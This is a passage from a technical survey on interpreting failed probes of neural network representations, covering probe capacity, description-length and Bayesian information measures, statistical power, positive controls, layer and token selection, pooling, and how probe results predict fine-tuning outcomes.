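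*Refit the Probe* (2026) examines small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking nested brackets. In some of these networks, neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe found much. The linear probe scored 0.560 on one layer and 0.572 on the next, and the MLP, which had one hidden layer, scored 0.525 and 0.517. The paper concludes that the low scores did not result from restricting the probe to linear functions.

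The result makes a simple nonlinear encoding less likely. But a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any linear probe exactly, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so the best MLP should never do worse than the best linear probe. If a larger probe scores lower than a linear one, its training fell short, and its failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The same kind of MLP slightly outperformed the linear probe on other models, so its training was at least adequate on those.

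### Probes on newer models

Recent studies of parts of speech have mostly used moderately sized MLPs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) trained probes with 50 hidden units on seven multilingual models and six languages, and built a control task for the tags. Selectivity was positive at every layer for every language except Igbo, and highest in the middle and later layers. Igbo's language family is rare in the models' training data, which may explain why its tags were harder to extract. But poor selectivity for Igbo doesn't show that the models had no information about its grammar, since at least one of them, AfroXLMR-large, reached reasonable selectivity in its deeper layers.

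In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared probe sizes on 25 models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They probed for inflection (such as past tense or plural) and lexeme (the base word that "walk" and "walked" share) rather than part of speech. Linear probes for inflection reached accuracies of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6 across languages. An MLP with 64 hidden units was less selective on average, so Hewitt and Liang's finding about probe size seems to hold for much larger models.

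For lexemes, selectivity was close to zero, even in early layers where accuracy was high. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that the high accuracy comes from surface correlations. A simpler explanation is that the word's form almost entirely determines both the lexeme and the control label. A probe that can identify the word will then do well on both tasks, and the difference in accuracy will be small however clearly the model represents the lexeme.

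Changing the size of the probe doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were generally more accurate than linear ones, but that the ranking of the models and the pattern across layers stayed the same. Comparisons between models or layers may be more robust than claims that a property is or isn't accessible, which depend on the absolute score.

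Published results may also understate how often larger probes fail. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used an MLP with 128 hidden units to probe Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters for parts of speech and six other properties. It excluded any task on which the probe's best score was less than 1.2 times a random baseline. This rule keeps noise out of comparisons between layers, but it also removes failed probes from the results.

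## Training data, layer and token position

Even a probe of the right kind and size can fail for reasons unrelated to the network, such as a shortage of labeled examples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that datasets in common probing collections range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. A large MLP probe might fail with hundreds of examples but succeed with 100,000 on the same representations.

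### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) makes the effort of learning a property part of the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, she would need −log₂ q bits for each label, where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. The total would be the probe's average loss times the number of labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must either send it or arrange for him to build it. The description length is the total number of bits, including the extra bits this takes.

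In the online code, Bob builds the probe himself. Alice sends a first block of labels without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. With K possible labels and a first block of n₁ examples,

online description length = n₁ log₂ K + the probe's total loss on each later block, before it trains on that block.

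As an example, take 800 balanced noun–verb labels and two representations, A and B. The losses below are invented.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Loss per label, A | Bits sent, A | Loss per label, B | Bits sent, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | First 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–400 | First 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | First 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 200 |
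| Total | | | 290 | | 555 |

Suppose the probe reaches a loss of 0.15 bits per label on both representations after training on all 800 labels. A researcher with only 100 labels would have measured 0.95 bits per label on B, barely better than guessing, and reported a failed probe. The online code length includes these higher losses from early in training. If Alice and Bob had shared the final probe from the beginning, sending the labels would have taken 800 × 0.15 = 120 bits, so learning the probe took an extra 170 bits for A and 435 for B.

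In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights. Sending them exactly would be wasteful, so she describes each weight by a distribution, which is narrow only where precision matters. Let α be a distribution over weights that she and Bob agreed on in advance, and β the distribution she chooses after seeing the labels. Then

variational description length = KL(β ‖ α) + the average total loss of probes drawn from β.

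The first term is the number of bits Alice needs to send the probe. If α is a standard normal distribution, a weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight that Alice leaves at the agreed distribution takes no bits.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag.

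| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random control tags were within 6 points of each other, but the variational code was more than five times as long for the control tags. With about 950,000 training words, the code took roughly 0.09 bits per word for the real tags and 0.5 for the control tags. The training method also removes units the probe doesn't need. It kept 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, but the code for the control tags was still much longer.

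Some of the difference comes from the control task itself. A list of random tags for tens of thousands of words takes many bits to write down, however well a representation is organised. Comparing representations on the same labels avoids this problem. Voita and Titov did this by comparing ELMo with a version that had random matrices in place of all the weights above the embeddings.

| Property and layer | Accuracy, trained / random | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
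|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, layer 1 | 97.8% / 95.7% | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
| Phrase type, layer 1 | 86.4% / 77.6% | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Coreference, layer 2 | 92.2% / 90.4% | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

For parts of speech, accuracy is only 2.1 points lower with the random network, but the online code is 53% longer. A probe can learn the tags from either network, but it needs more examples with the random one. The two types of code don't always give the same result. On coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for layer 2 is slightly shorter for the random network, while the online code is clearly longer. The random network also kept ELMo's trained embeddings, so the comparison probably understates the effect of training.

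If a probe learns nothing, its description length is about n·H(T), the number of labels times the entropy of the tag. A result close to that value shows that n examples were not enough for this probe, but 10n might be. The losses on successive blocks are more useful, because a loss still falling at the last block suggests that the probe needs more data.

### Information relative to the data seen

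Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a quantity that depends explicitly on the number of labels. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

The first term is the agent's expected loss when it predicts the tag T without the representation R, and the second is its loss with the representation. Both are averages over the true distribution, so mistaken beliefs increase the agent's loss. If the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, the quantity converges to ordinary mutual information as N grows, under standard conditions. If they don't, it converges to the usable information for that family of probes. Description length, by contrast, keeps growing with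 the dataset.

Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but an agent believes that they match two thirds of the time. Its expected loss in predicting the second coin is 1 bit if it ignores the first coin and about 1.085 bits if it uses it, so the first coin gives it about −0.085 bits of information. The quantity can also be negative for a probe trained on only a few examples, because the probe fits chance patterns in its training data that don't hold in new data.

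Pimentel and Cotterell measured the effect of the amount of training data in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using anywhere from one example to the full dataset. When the probes had few labels for the grammatical relations between English words, vectors from BERT and its relatives gave negative information, while fastText's gave positive information. With more data, ALBERT did best in English. Random word embeddings were much harder to learn from than fastText's, but in English their part-of-speech results slowly approached fastText's, as one would expect if both identify the word and differ only in how easily a probe can use that information.

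The part-of-speech curves had nearly levelled off in three of the four languages, but the curves for grammatical relations had not. A poor score for relations at the largest dataset size could therefore reflect a lack of data. The negative values also depend on the training method. Pimentel and Cotterell gave the probes' weights only a weak prior and used the single best-fitting set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. The probes could therefore overfit more easily than a full Bayesian agent would.

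### Scaling, regularisation and rare labels

Even with enough data, training a probe can fail if some entries of the vectors are much larger than others. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B's vectors and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B's.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated entries have standard deviations of 100 and 1, and gradient descent fits a linear probe to them with squared error. Each step multiplies the remaining error in a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance of the corresponding entry. The step size must stay below 2/10,000, or the first weight will diverge. The error in the second weight therefore shrinks by at most 0.02% per step and takes at least about 3,500 steps to halve. If the property depends on the second entry,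 the probe will fail when training stops after a few hundred steps.

Standardising each entry, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this problem. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, it raised the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions share the variance, from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. He used it to correct geometric tests rather than trained probes, and modern optimisers are less sensitive to scale than plain gradient descent. But scale also changes the effect of regularisation. If we divide all the vectors by 100, a linear probe needs weights 100 times larger to make the same predictions, so a penalty on squared weights becomes 10,000 times larger.

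The right penalty is hard to guess in advance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tuned truthfulness probes for Llama 3.3 70B, starting with a regularisation strength of 1 and ending with 0.0001. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend training probes over a wide range of settings and trusting a comparison more if it holds across them. This soon takes a lot of computation. Testing 12 layers with two kinds of probe and 50 settings of each requires 1,200 probes for one property, not counting controls.

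Rare labels reduce the effective size of a dataset. If a tag applies to 5% of words, a sample of 1,000 words contains only about 50 positive examples, and a linear probe on BERT has to learn 769 parameters from them. Giving those examples more weight in the loss keeps the negative examples from dominating training, but adds no information about what the positive examples have in common.

### Confidence intervals and power

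A score is also uncertain because the test set is finite. If a probe gets 53% on 400 balanced test items, the standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 400), or about 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 58%. The probe's true accuracy could therefore be at chance or well above it. If the true accuracy is 53%, the test would need about 2,200 items to have an 80% probability of distinguishing the probe from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. This probability is called the power of the test, and Zhu and colleagues also use 0.8 as the standard for a reliable comparison.

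To compare two probes on the same items, they use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items where exactly one of them is right. If the first probe alone is right on b items and the second alone on c, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the probe gets 53% of 400 items and a baseline gets 50%, a difference of 12 items. If they split 16 to 4, the statistic is 7.2 and the difference is significant. If they split 56 to 44, it is 1.44 and the difference could easily be chance. The two accuracies alone cannot tell us which case we are in.

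Zhu and colleagues also propose a formula for the number of training examples. For a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 entries, it gives 40,000 examples to get within 5 points of the best possible accuracy. But the calculation counts the possible probes as 2³² times the number of weights. Since each weight can take 2³² values independently, the correct count is 2³² raised to the power of the number of weights, and the formula then gives about 73 million examples. This larger figure is a worst-case guarantee, and probes usually need far fewer examples. The recommended sizes gave a power above 0.8 in their experiments, so they may still be useful as a rule of thumb.

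Many recent studies report AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the standard deviation of this measure when the scores are unrelated to the labels:

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)],

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 200 of each, it is 0.029. With 20 positives and 380 negatives, it is 0.066, so the same 400 items give a much less precise result.

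Hai and Li study probes for demographic attributes, such as the gender of the person a text describes. On sentence pairs that differ only in a word like "man" or "woman", AUROC was close to 1. In realistic collections, most texts contain no such word. Let α be the fraction that do, and suppose the probe reads those texts perfectly. It ranks a positive and a negative text correctly if at least one has a marker, and tosses a coin otherwise, so

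AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2.

The result is 0.755 if 30% of texts have a marker and 0.549 if 5% do. Under Hai and Li's assumptions, a larger probe cannot improve on these results, because the unmarked texts contain no information about the label. With 100 balanced test texts, about 16% must have a marker for the audit to have 80% power at the 5% level. With 10,000 texts, 1.4% is enough.

The simplified formula in Hai and Li's abstract gives too low a threshold for language models. It assumes weakly separated classes, but they measured a separation of at least 8.3 standard deviations, and at that value the formula gives about 6% instead of 16%. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that below the threshold an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

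Standard error formulas also assume independent examples. Hai and Li ran their entire procedure on random noise and found that treating five repeated splits of the same sample as independent produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time, instead of 5%. The same mistake makes the confidence interval around a null result too narrow, so it appears to rule out more than it does.

### Positive controls and planted signals

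A confidence interval describes how well this particular probe did. To check whether the experiment could have detected the property if the vectors contained it, the experimenter can run a positive control, which uses the same pipeline to probe for a property that should be detectable. For example, if a probe for verb tense fails at some layer, the experimenter can keep the texts, the number of labels and the training settings, and probe for a property that earlier work has read easily from the same place. If this probe also fails, the first failure is only weak evidence that the vectors lack tense information.

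Reblitz-Richardson found such a case in OLMo 3 7B Instruct, at the token just before the model begins its answer. He was testing whether certain directions lie within a three-dimensional subspace built from moral content. Held-out moral directions should have scored well, but they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. A low score for any other direction at that position would therefore not show that the direction was unrelated to moral content. The vectors there varied along fewer directions than those at the request's tokens, with a participation ratio of 14.7 compared with 40 or more.

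The property used in a successful positive control may be much easier to detect than the property of interest. Planting a signal tests the probe's sensitivity more finely. The experimenter adds a small shift along some direction to the vectors of one class, reruns the whole experiment, and repeats this with larger shifts until the probe reliably detects the shift.

Rerunning everything matters because the probe has to learn the direction from its training data. Suppose each of 768 entries is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we separate two classes by half a standard deviation along one direction. A linear probe using the true direction would be right 60% of the time. A probe that estimates the direction from the difference between the class averages gets about 54% with 2,000 training examples and 58% with 20,000. The earlier score of 53% on 400 test items could therefore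 come from a signal that would give 60% accuracy if the probe used the true direction.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) tested whether descriptors of 148 checkpoints, copies of networks saved during training, could predict the part of a response that conventional measurements did not. The result was negative. To check it, the paper planted that unpredicted part of the response as a signal at six strengths.

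| Planted strength | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.161 | 0.142 | 0.176 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 0.325 |

Detection became reliable at a strength of 1, when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one already in the descriptors. The negative result therefore rules out a strong linear signal but leaves open a wide range of weaker ones, about which the paper makes no claim. Reporting the weakest detectable signal is more informative than reporting only that nothing was found, but it covers only the kind of signal that the experimenter planted. For example, a pipeline that detects a shift in one direction may miss a property that lies on a circle.

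### Choosing a layer

A property may be readable at one layer but not at another. *DePass* (2025) trained linear probes on the last token of true and false statements in Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers, so probing only an early layer could have given a much weaker result.

Probe accuracy can change abruptly from one layer to the next. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* placed a wrong intermediate answer in the context of arithmetic problems and probed for its presence. At the last token's embedding, AUROC was exactly 0.500 in all five models tested. One layer later it was 0.38 to 0.41 higher, and in the best layer it was above 0.98. The probe fails at the embedding because the information isn't there yet. It arrives when the first layer copies content from earlier positions. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which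 limits the information in all of a layer's vectors together, so a single position can still gain information from the others.

Later layers can also make a property harder for a linear probe to read. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, probed a 24-layer speech model for which word a short recording contained. The linear probe did best in the middle layers. The researchers then froze the vectors at each layer and trained all the layers above it as part of the probe. This larger probe always extracted more information about the word than the linear one, so many of the later vectors still contained word information in a form that the linear probe could not read.

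Failure at a single layer is therefore weak evidence for a negative claim about the whole network. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a probe's score fell and then partly recovered with depth, and that the fall began at different layers in different model families. It recommends plotting the score at every layer. But reporting only the best layer biases the result upward. If 32 layers each had an independent chance-level score on 400 balanced items, the highest would average about 55%. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so the real bias is smaller, but the experimenter should still choose the layer using separate data.

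### Choosing a token

Most truthfulness probes read the vector at the last token of a statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that this assumes the model carries the relevant signal to the end. In "Boston is in the US.", the claim is complete at "US", and the vector at the full stop need not encode the claim's truth value in a form a probe can read. Probing too early also fails, because a left-to-right model computes each token's vector without using later tokens.

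The problem is worse in text the model has generated. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the final token often comes after the answer has drifted off topic or begun to repeat itself. It cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes did substantially better on the tokens that state the answer. Finding those tokens takes an extra step, and a mistake in that step gives the probe the wrong input. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to find them and measured its accuracy at 96.62%. The layer-selection paper instead uses the last token of the first generated sentence, since models often state their answer there.

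The identity of the last token may matter less. When *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) changed the end of a prompt from a colon to a full stop, its probes found very similar truth directions, especially in later layers. Comparisons between model families need more care because each family marks the start of the model's turn with its own sequence of tokens. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that the third token from the end can therefore be a different kind of token in each family. A probe that works on one family may fail on another only because it read the wrong kind of token.

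### Pooling over tokens

If it isn't known which token to read, a probe can combine them all. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three approaches: using the last token, scoring every token and averaging the scores, and learning a weight for each token (attention pooling). For a linear probe, averaging the scores before turning them into a probability gives the same result as scoring the average vector.

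Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly when only a few tokens carry the information. Suppose the scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that in positive texts one token's score is higher by 4. In a text of N tokens, this raises the average by only 4/N, while the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The classes are therefore 4/√N standard deviations apart, and accuracy falls towards chance as the text gets longer. Classifying by the highest score instead of the average loses much less accuracy.

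| Tokens in the text | Accuracy from the average | Accuracy from the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 16 | 69% | 93% |
| 400 | 54% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 69% |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes that look for harmful content in long inputs can miss a short harmful passage because averaging over tokens dilutes it, even with learned weights. The paper's probes instead use the highest token score, or the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens.

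Averaging does better when the evidence is spread across many tokens. If every token in a 400-token text had a score higher by 0.2, a single token would give 54% accuracy and the average would give 98%. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) similarly argues that pooling can recover a signal that no single position retains. *LMK > CLS* (2026) found that averaging extended well to long inputs in text-embedding models, even though it gives irrelevant tokens the same weight as relevant ones.

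Studies of truthfulness disagree about whether averaging over tokens works best. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) settled on averaged tokens at layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, but it had already used averaging to choose the five layers on which it compared the alternatives, which gave averaging an advantage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the last token worked better in a Llama model. The last token reached an AUROC of 0.957, while averaging lowered it by 0.016 and taking the highest score lowered it by 0.051, and the 95% intervals for both differences excluded zero. However, the probe was fitted only at the last token and then applied to the others, where the vectors may be arranged differently. The paper acknowledges that the AUROC might not have fallen if the probe had been trained on all the tokens.

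## What a failed probe predicts about downstream use

People often use a probe's score to predict how well a model will work in an application. A team choosing between two image models may train a linear probe on each and adopt the one that scores higher. Whether a failed probe predicts a failed application depends on what will use the vectors: a new classifier trained on the frozen model, the model itself after fine-tuning (further training that changes its weights), or the model's own later layers.

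### A new classifier on frozen vectors

Suppose a company stores a vector for each customer message and wants to train a linear classifier on these vectors to flag complaints. Training a linear probe to detect complaints from a sample of the vectors, with as many labels as the company will have, follows the same procedure. If the probe does no better than the base rate, the classifier very likely won't either. The classifier would fail whether the vectors lack the information or hold it in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

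A failed probe predicts downstream performance less reliably the more the application differs from the probing setup. For example, a property the probe failed to learn may become learnable with more labels, as Pimentel and Cotterell found for grammatical relations. Someone who expects to collect more labels later can check for this by training the probe on samples of increasing size and seeing whether its loss is still falling at the largest.

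The new classifier may also receive inputs that the probe did not. "It stopped after a week" is a complaint if the customer bought a washing machine and praise if the customer bought cough medicine. A probe on the message vector alone could be at chance on such sentences, while a classifier that also receives the product category, and can combine it with the vector, gets them right.

The forecast can also change with the measure of success. In the earlier example of a tag that applies to 50 words in 1,000, the best possible probe was no more accurate than always answering "no", but it could still pick out a group of 100 words that contained 40 of the 50. If the application uses the vectors to draw up a shortlist for a person to check, that person has to check only 100 words instead of 1,000, but the shortlist misses 10 of the 50 tagged words.

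Failure on a detailed property also doesn't imply failure on a coarser one. A probe that can't identify which of 400 products a message is about may still identify the department. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed property, they also hold the same information about anything computed from it. However, a limited decoder can succeed on a detailed property and fail on one computed from it. When the ten digits lie on a circle, a yes-or-no linear probe for evenness does no better than chance, but a linear classifier with ten outputs identifies every digit. A user who needs to know whether the digit is even can train the ten-way classifier and check whether the digit it predicts is even.

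The new decoder may even be part of another network. In model stitching, researchers train a small map that converts one network's vectors into a form that another network's later layers can use, and measure how well the combined network performs. Almudévar and Ortega show that training this map to minimise cross-entropy amounts to estimating a form of usable information, where the family of decoders consists of the second network's fixed layers preceded by any of the permitted maps. These layers are usually nonlinear, so stitching can succeed on vectors where a linear probe has failed, even if the map is linear. A good map from the first network to the second doesn't guarantee a good map back, because the second network may have discarded information that the first one kept.

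### Masked autoencoders

The case that did most to show that probing and fine-tuning can give different results comes from image recognition. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. During training they hid a random 75% of the patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, had to reconstruct the missing pixels from the vectors of the visible patches. They then discarded the decoder and tested the remaining network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

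They compared it with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. Contrastive methods train a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and different vectors to different images. The table gives accuracy for the large version of the network, which has 24 blocks (layers).

| Part trained on labelled images | Masked autoencoder | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier only | 73.5% | 77.6% |
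| Whole network | 84.9% | 84.1% |

Neither linear probe failed outright, since guessing would score 0.1%. But a team that chose a model by its linear probe score would have picked the one that did slightly worse after fine-tuning.

Partial fine-tuning, which trains only the last few blocks and the classifier, shows where the masked autoencoder overtakes MoCo v3. When He and colleagues trained just the last block along with the classifier, the masked autoencoder's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%. Training half of that block was enough to reach 79.1%. With four blocks trained, the masked autoencoder was 2.6 points ahead of MoCo v3.

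Training the last block while the other 23 stay frozen is the same as attaching a large probe to the output of block 23. The linear classifier has about a million weights and reads one vector per image. The block adds more than 12 million weights, nonlinear units, and attention over all the patches. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that was already in the frozen vectors, in a form that the linear probe could not read.

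The training objectives help explain why. Contrastive training compares whole-image vectors, so it tends to group images with similar content, and a linear classifier can separate such groups easily. A masked autoencoder only has to produce vectors that its nonlinear decoder can use. Kaiming He and colleagues varied the decoder's depth and found that the linear probe scored 65.5% with one block and 73.5% with eight. This eight-point gap almost disappeared after fine-tuning, when the scores were 84.8% and 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the last blocks of the main network probably have to do more of the pixel reconstruction, which leaves their output less suited to recognising objects.

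### Attentive probing

A linear probe on an image model usually reads either the average of the patch vectors or the vector of one special token that is meant to summarise the image. Masked autoencoders have no objective that trains such a summary. An attentive probe leaves the network frozen but learns which patches to read. In its simplest form, it learns a query vector u, gives patch i the weight

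aᵢ = exp(u·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·rⱼ),

and passes the weighted average Σ aᵢrᵢ to a linear classifier. Here rᵢ is the vector of patch i. If a small bird occupies four patches out of 196, the plain average gives those patches 2% of the weight, while a good query could give them nearly all of it.

Psomas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention, Please!* that linear probing underestimates models trained by masking because these models spread information across patches. Their attentive probe uses several queries and leaves out some of the matrices of standard attention, which reduces the number of parameters. It beat linear probing across seven benchmarks and also helped with models trained by other methods. So masked autoencoders did worse in linear probing partly because of how the probe combined the patches, and researchers can correct that without fine-tuning the model.

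An attentive probe predicts how well a classifier will perform on frozen vectors if the application can store and read the vector for every patch. If the application keeps only one averaged vector per image, a linear probe is the more relevant test. Neither probe's result reflects the new features that the network may learn during fine-tuning.

Across many models, probe scores still help predict performance after fine-tuning. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, found that the accuracies of only three probing tests could predict the fine-tuned performance of language models, with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of their baselines. Such a prediction combines several probes and uses data from other models to estimate how much each one matters, but a single failed probe comes with no such estimate.

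### Which features fine-tuning picks up

Fine-tuned accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong feature of the input, which probes help to predict. This can happen because several features often fit the training labels equally well. For example, if the word "refund" appears in every complaint in the training data and nowhere else, a model can score perfectly by detecting that word and then miss a complaint that doesn't contain it.

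In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) ask why language models often rely on shallow cues after fine-tuning, even though probes can extract rich grammatical features from the pre-trained models. They hypothesized that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. They measured ease of extraction by description length. In experiments with both artificial and more natural sentences, they found statistically significant correlations that supported the hypothesis.

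A small calculation shows how the two factors can interact. Suppose a shallow cue s and the feature t that determines the label each equal +1 or −1, and they agree in 95% of the training examples. The vector has one entry equal to 3s and another equal to t, so the cue is easier to learn. A linear classifier trained on this vector by gradient descent with squared error, starting from zero weights, at first relies mostly on the cue and is wrong whenever s and t disagree. The 5% of examples where they disagree gradually correct this. If they disagreed in only 1% of examples, the correction would take about five times as many steps, and training might stop before it happened. If both entries had the same scale, the classifier would give more weight to t from the first step.

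The calculation is only an illustration, because real fine-tuning changes the vectors as well as the classifier. But it suggests that a model fine-tuned after a failed probe will probably rely on an easier feature if the training data contain one that predicts the labels almost as well. If they don't, the model may still learn the feature the probe missed, given enough examples.

A model can represent a feature before it starts to rely on it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. It first tested whether each model could learn a grammatical or a surface feature from labels that fitted only one of them. Then it fine-tuned the models on labels that fitted both features and tested which one they used. The models could represent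 the grammatical features after relatively little training, but only the published model regularly relied on them over the surface features. A successful probe for grammar on one of the models trained on less text would therefore have been a poor guide to which feature that model would use.

The same preference seems to extend beyond training on labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the hypothesis to models trained on rewards and concluded that they also favour features that are easier to extract.

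### The model's own layers as decoders

Unlike a probe, the model's later layers are nonlinear and can read the vectors of other tokens. They were also trained together with the earlier layers, so they can use an encoding that a new classifier would need many examples to learn.

A linear probe is closest to the network's own remaining computation at the end of the network. A language model scores possible next tokens by normalising its final vector and multiplying it by an output matrix, which is nearly a linear probe with one output per token. If a well-trained linear probe can't predict an answer from the final vector, the model is unlikely to produce that answer as its next token. At earlier layers, more computation remains, so the probe is a worse substitute for it.

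In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of decoder directly. They gave language models short Python programs whose answer was always a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the answer from the vector at the prompt's last token. They also inserted that vector, at the same layer, into a second prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. To correct for bias toward certain digits on the second prompt, they subtracted the scores the model produced on that prompt without the inserted vector.

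In 74.2% of the samples, the probe was first right at the same layer as the model's own decoding or at an earlier one. In the rest, the model's layers could already decode the answer from a vector on which the probe was still wrong, so the probe's failure would have been a bad predictor of downstream use at those layers. Some of these cases may be luck, since a decoder that guesses among ten digits at every layer will often be right at one or more of them.

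In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the answer became readable to the probe an average of 10.7 layers before both decoders were right at once. Chen and colleagues define the end point of this gap in a way that rules out negative values, so the gap doesn't prove that probes always come first. It stayed at about ten layers when they required each decoder to be right for two or three layers in a row.

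The subtraction also seems to hide some of what the model can decode. For 1,460 programs, the model answered correctly even though the two decoders were never right at the same layer. When Chen and colleagues inserted the last-layer vectors for these programs, the decoding was right only 28.4% of the time. They suggest that the model relied on the original program in the other cases. But no attention remains after the last layer to read the program, and the inserted vector gives exactly the model's own scores. The difference must therefore come from the correction or from how they grouped the other tokens.

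### When the probe fails at every layer

The probe was wrong at every layer for about 650 of the main model's 24,300 programs. Chen and colleagues note that the answer may still be present in some other form. Their figures imply that the model answered between 40 and 65 of these programs correctly (6% to 10%), no better than picking a digit at random. In this experiment, then, a linear probe's failure at every layer was a good predictor of a wrong answer.

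This result is stronger than one would expect from a probe at a single layer, for two reasons. First, the series of probes includes the last layer, where the model's readout is nearly linear. Second, the probe has to predict the correct answer rather than the model's output. If the model computes the wrong digit, its final vector encodes that digit, and a probe for the correct one will usually fail. In that case, the model's mistake causes the probe to fail, so the failed probe doesn't explain the mistake.

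The opposite mismatch was more common. In many programs, the probe found the right answer at some layer, but the model's own layers never decoded it from the transferred vector. Chen and colleagues took 50 such programs from each of six types, all with a wrong final answer, and mixed the vector from the layer where the probe first succeeded into a layer near the end. This corrected 22% to 38% of the answers, depending on the type of program. On programs that the model had already solved, accuracy stayed between 84% and 100% after the same change. Disturbing a layer can sometimes produce the right digit by accident, but the corrections suggest that some vectors held an answer that the later layers could have used and ordinarily did not.

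### A vector can matter without containing the answer

Suppose the two entries from the earlier product example, x₁ and x₂, are in different tokens' vectors, and the model outputs their product. No probe of any size could predict the output from the vector containing x₁ alone. Yet reversing the sign of x₁ always reverses the sign of the output.

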